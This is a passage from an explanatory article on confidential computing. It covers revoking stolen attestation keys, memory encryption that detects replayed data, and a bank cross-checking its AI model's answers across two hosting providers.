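All these schemes protect well against an outsider who pretends to be a reputable provider, but much less against the provider itself, which can sign a certificate for a server and then attach an interposer to it. The bank would still have to trust the provider to control access to the building, even if it no longer had to trust every administrator. Apple's arrangement for its own servers is stricter because it adds inspections, seals and an outside observer.

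### Revoking stolen keys

A vendor can revoke a stolen key only after somebody notices the theft, which is hard to notice because a forged report looks genuine and the thief can remove his device afterwards. An organisation that issues its own certificates, as Sakurai proposes, can at least revoke one without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which Intel releases repaired components, operators install them, and customers use attestation to check the installation. This works for flaws that an update can remove. After TEE.fail, a server would get new keys with the update, but its owner could steal those too. For Milan, the bank's best option is to refuse all processors of that generation. A thief with a Milan secret can't pose as a newer processor, because AMD's certificate ties the key to his Milan chip.

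A thief may also have taken the key before the provider bought the server. Elod raises this possibility for second-hand processors in a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. If the key came from processor 104 before the provider installed it, the forged report would pass the check against the bank's list. Intel's ownership statements use a number that changes when the operator resets the machine's attestation data, so a careful provider would reset each server on arrival and sign a statement only for the new number.

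### Memory encryption that detects old data

The lasting remedy is encryption that produces a different result each time the same data is written, and that detects changed or outdated data. Suppose the toy processor also adds the number of times it has written to an address. At address 5, a 7 in the first write becomes 7 + 5 + 20 + 1 = 33. A 7 in the third write becomes 35, so the observer can no longer tell that both writes stored the same number.

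To detect a discarded write, the processor also has to store the correct count and check it at every read. A server has too much memory for all the counts to fit on the chip. If the counts are in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old count along with the old data. The processor can protect the counts with a tree of digests and keep only the top digest on the chip, but then a single read may require several more reads.

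Intel's older processors for personal computers had stronger protection of this kind, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped it on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte. Newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity check, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. The check probably wouldn't stop DDRop, because old data still matches its old check value. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

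### Comparing two providers

The Ritual engineer notes that adding providers improves integrity but weakens secrecy. If the bank ran its assistant at two providers, one honest provider would be enough to expose altered answers from the other, but somebody could steal the weights from either one.

The bank could send only one question in 100 to the second provider, and choose which ones after the first provider had answered, so that the first couldn't treat them differently. The two servers would have to choose words in the same way, and the bank would have to allow for small numerical differences. If the first provider altered 1% of a million answers, about 100 of the altered ones would be among those checked. If it altered only ten, the bank would have about a 10% chance of catching any of them.
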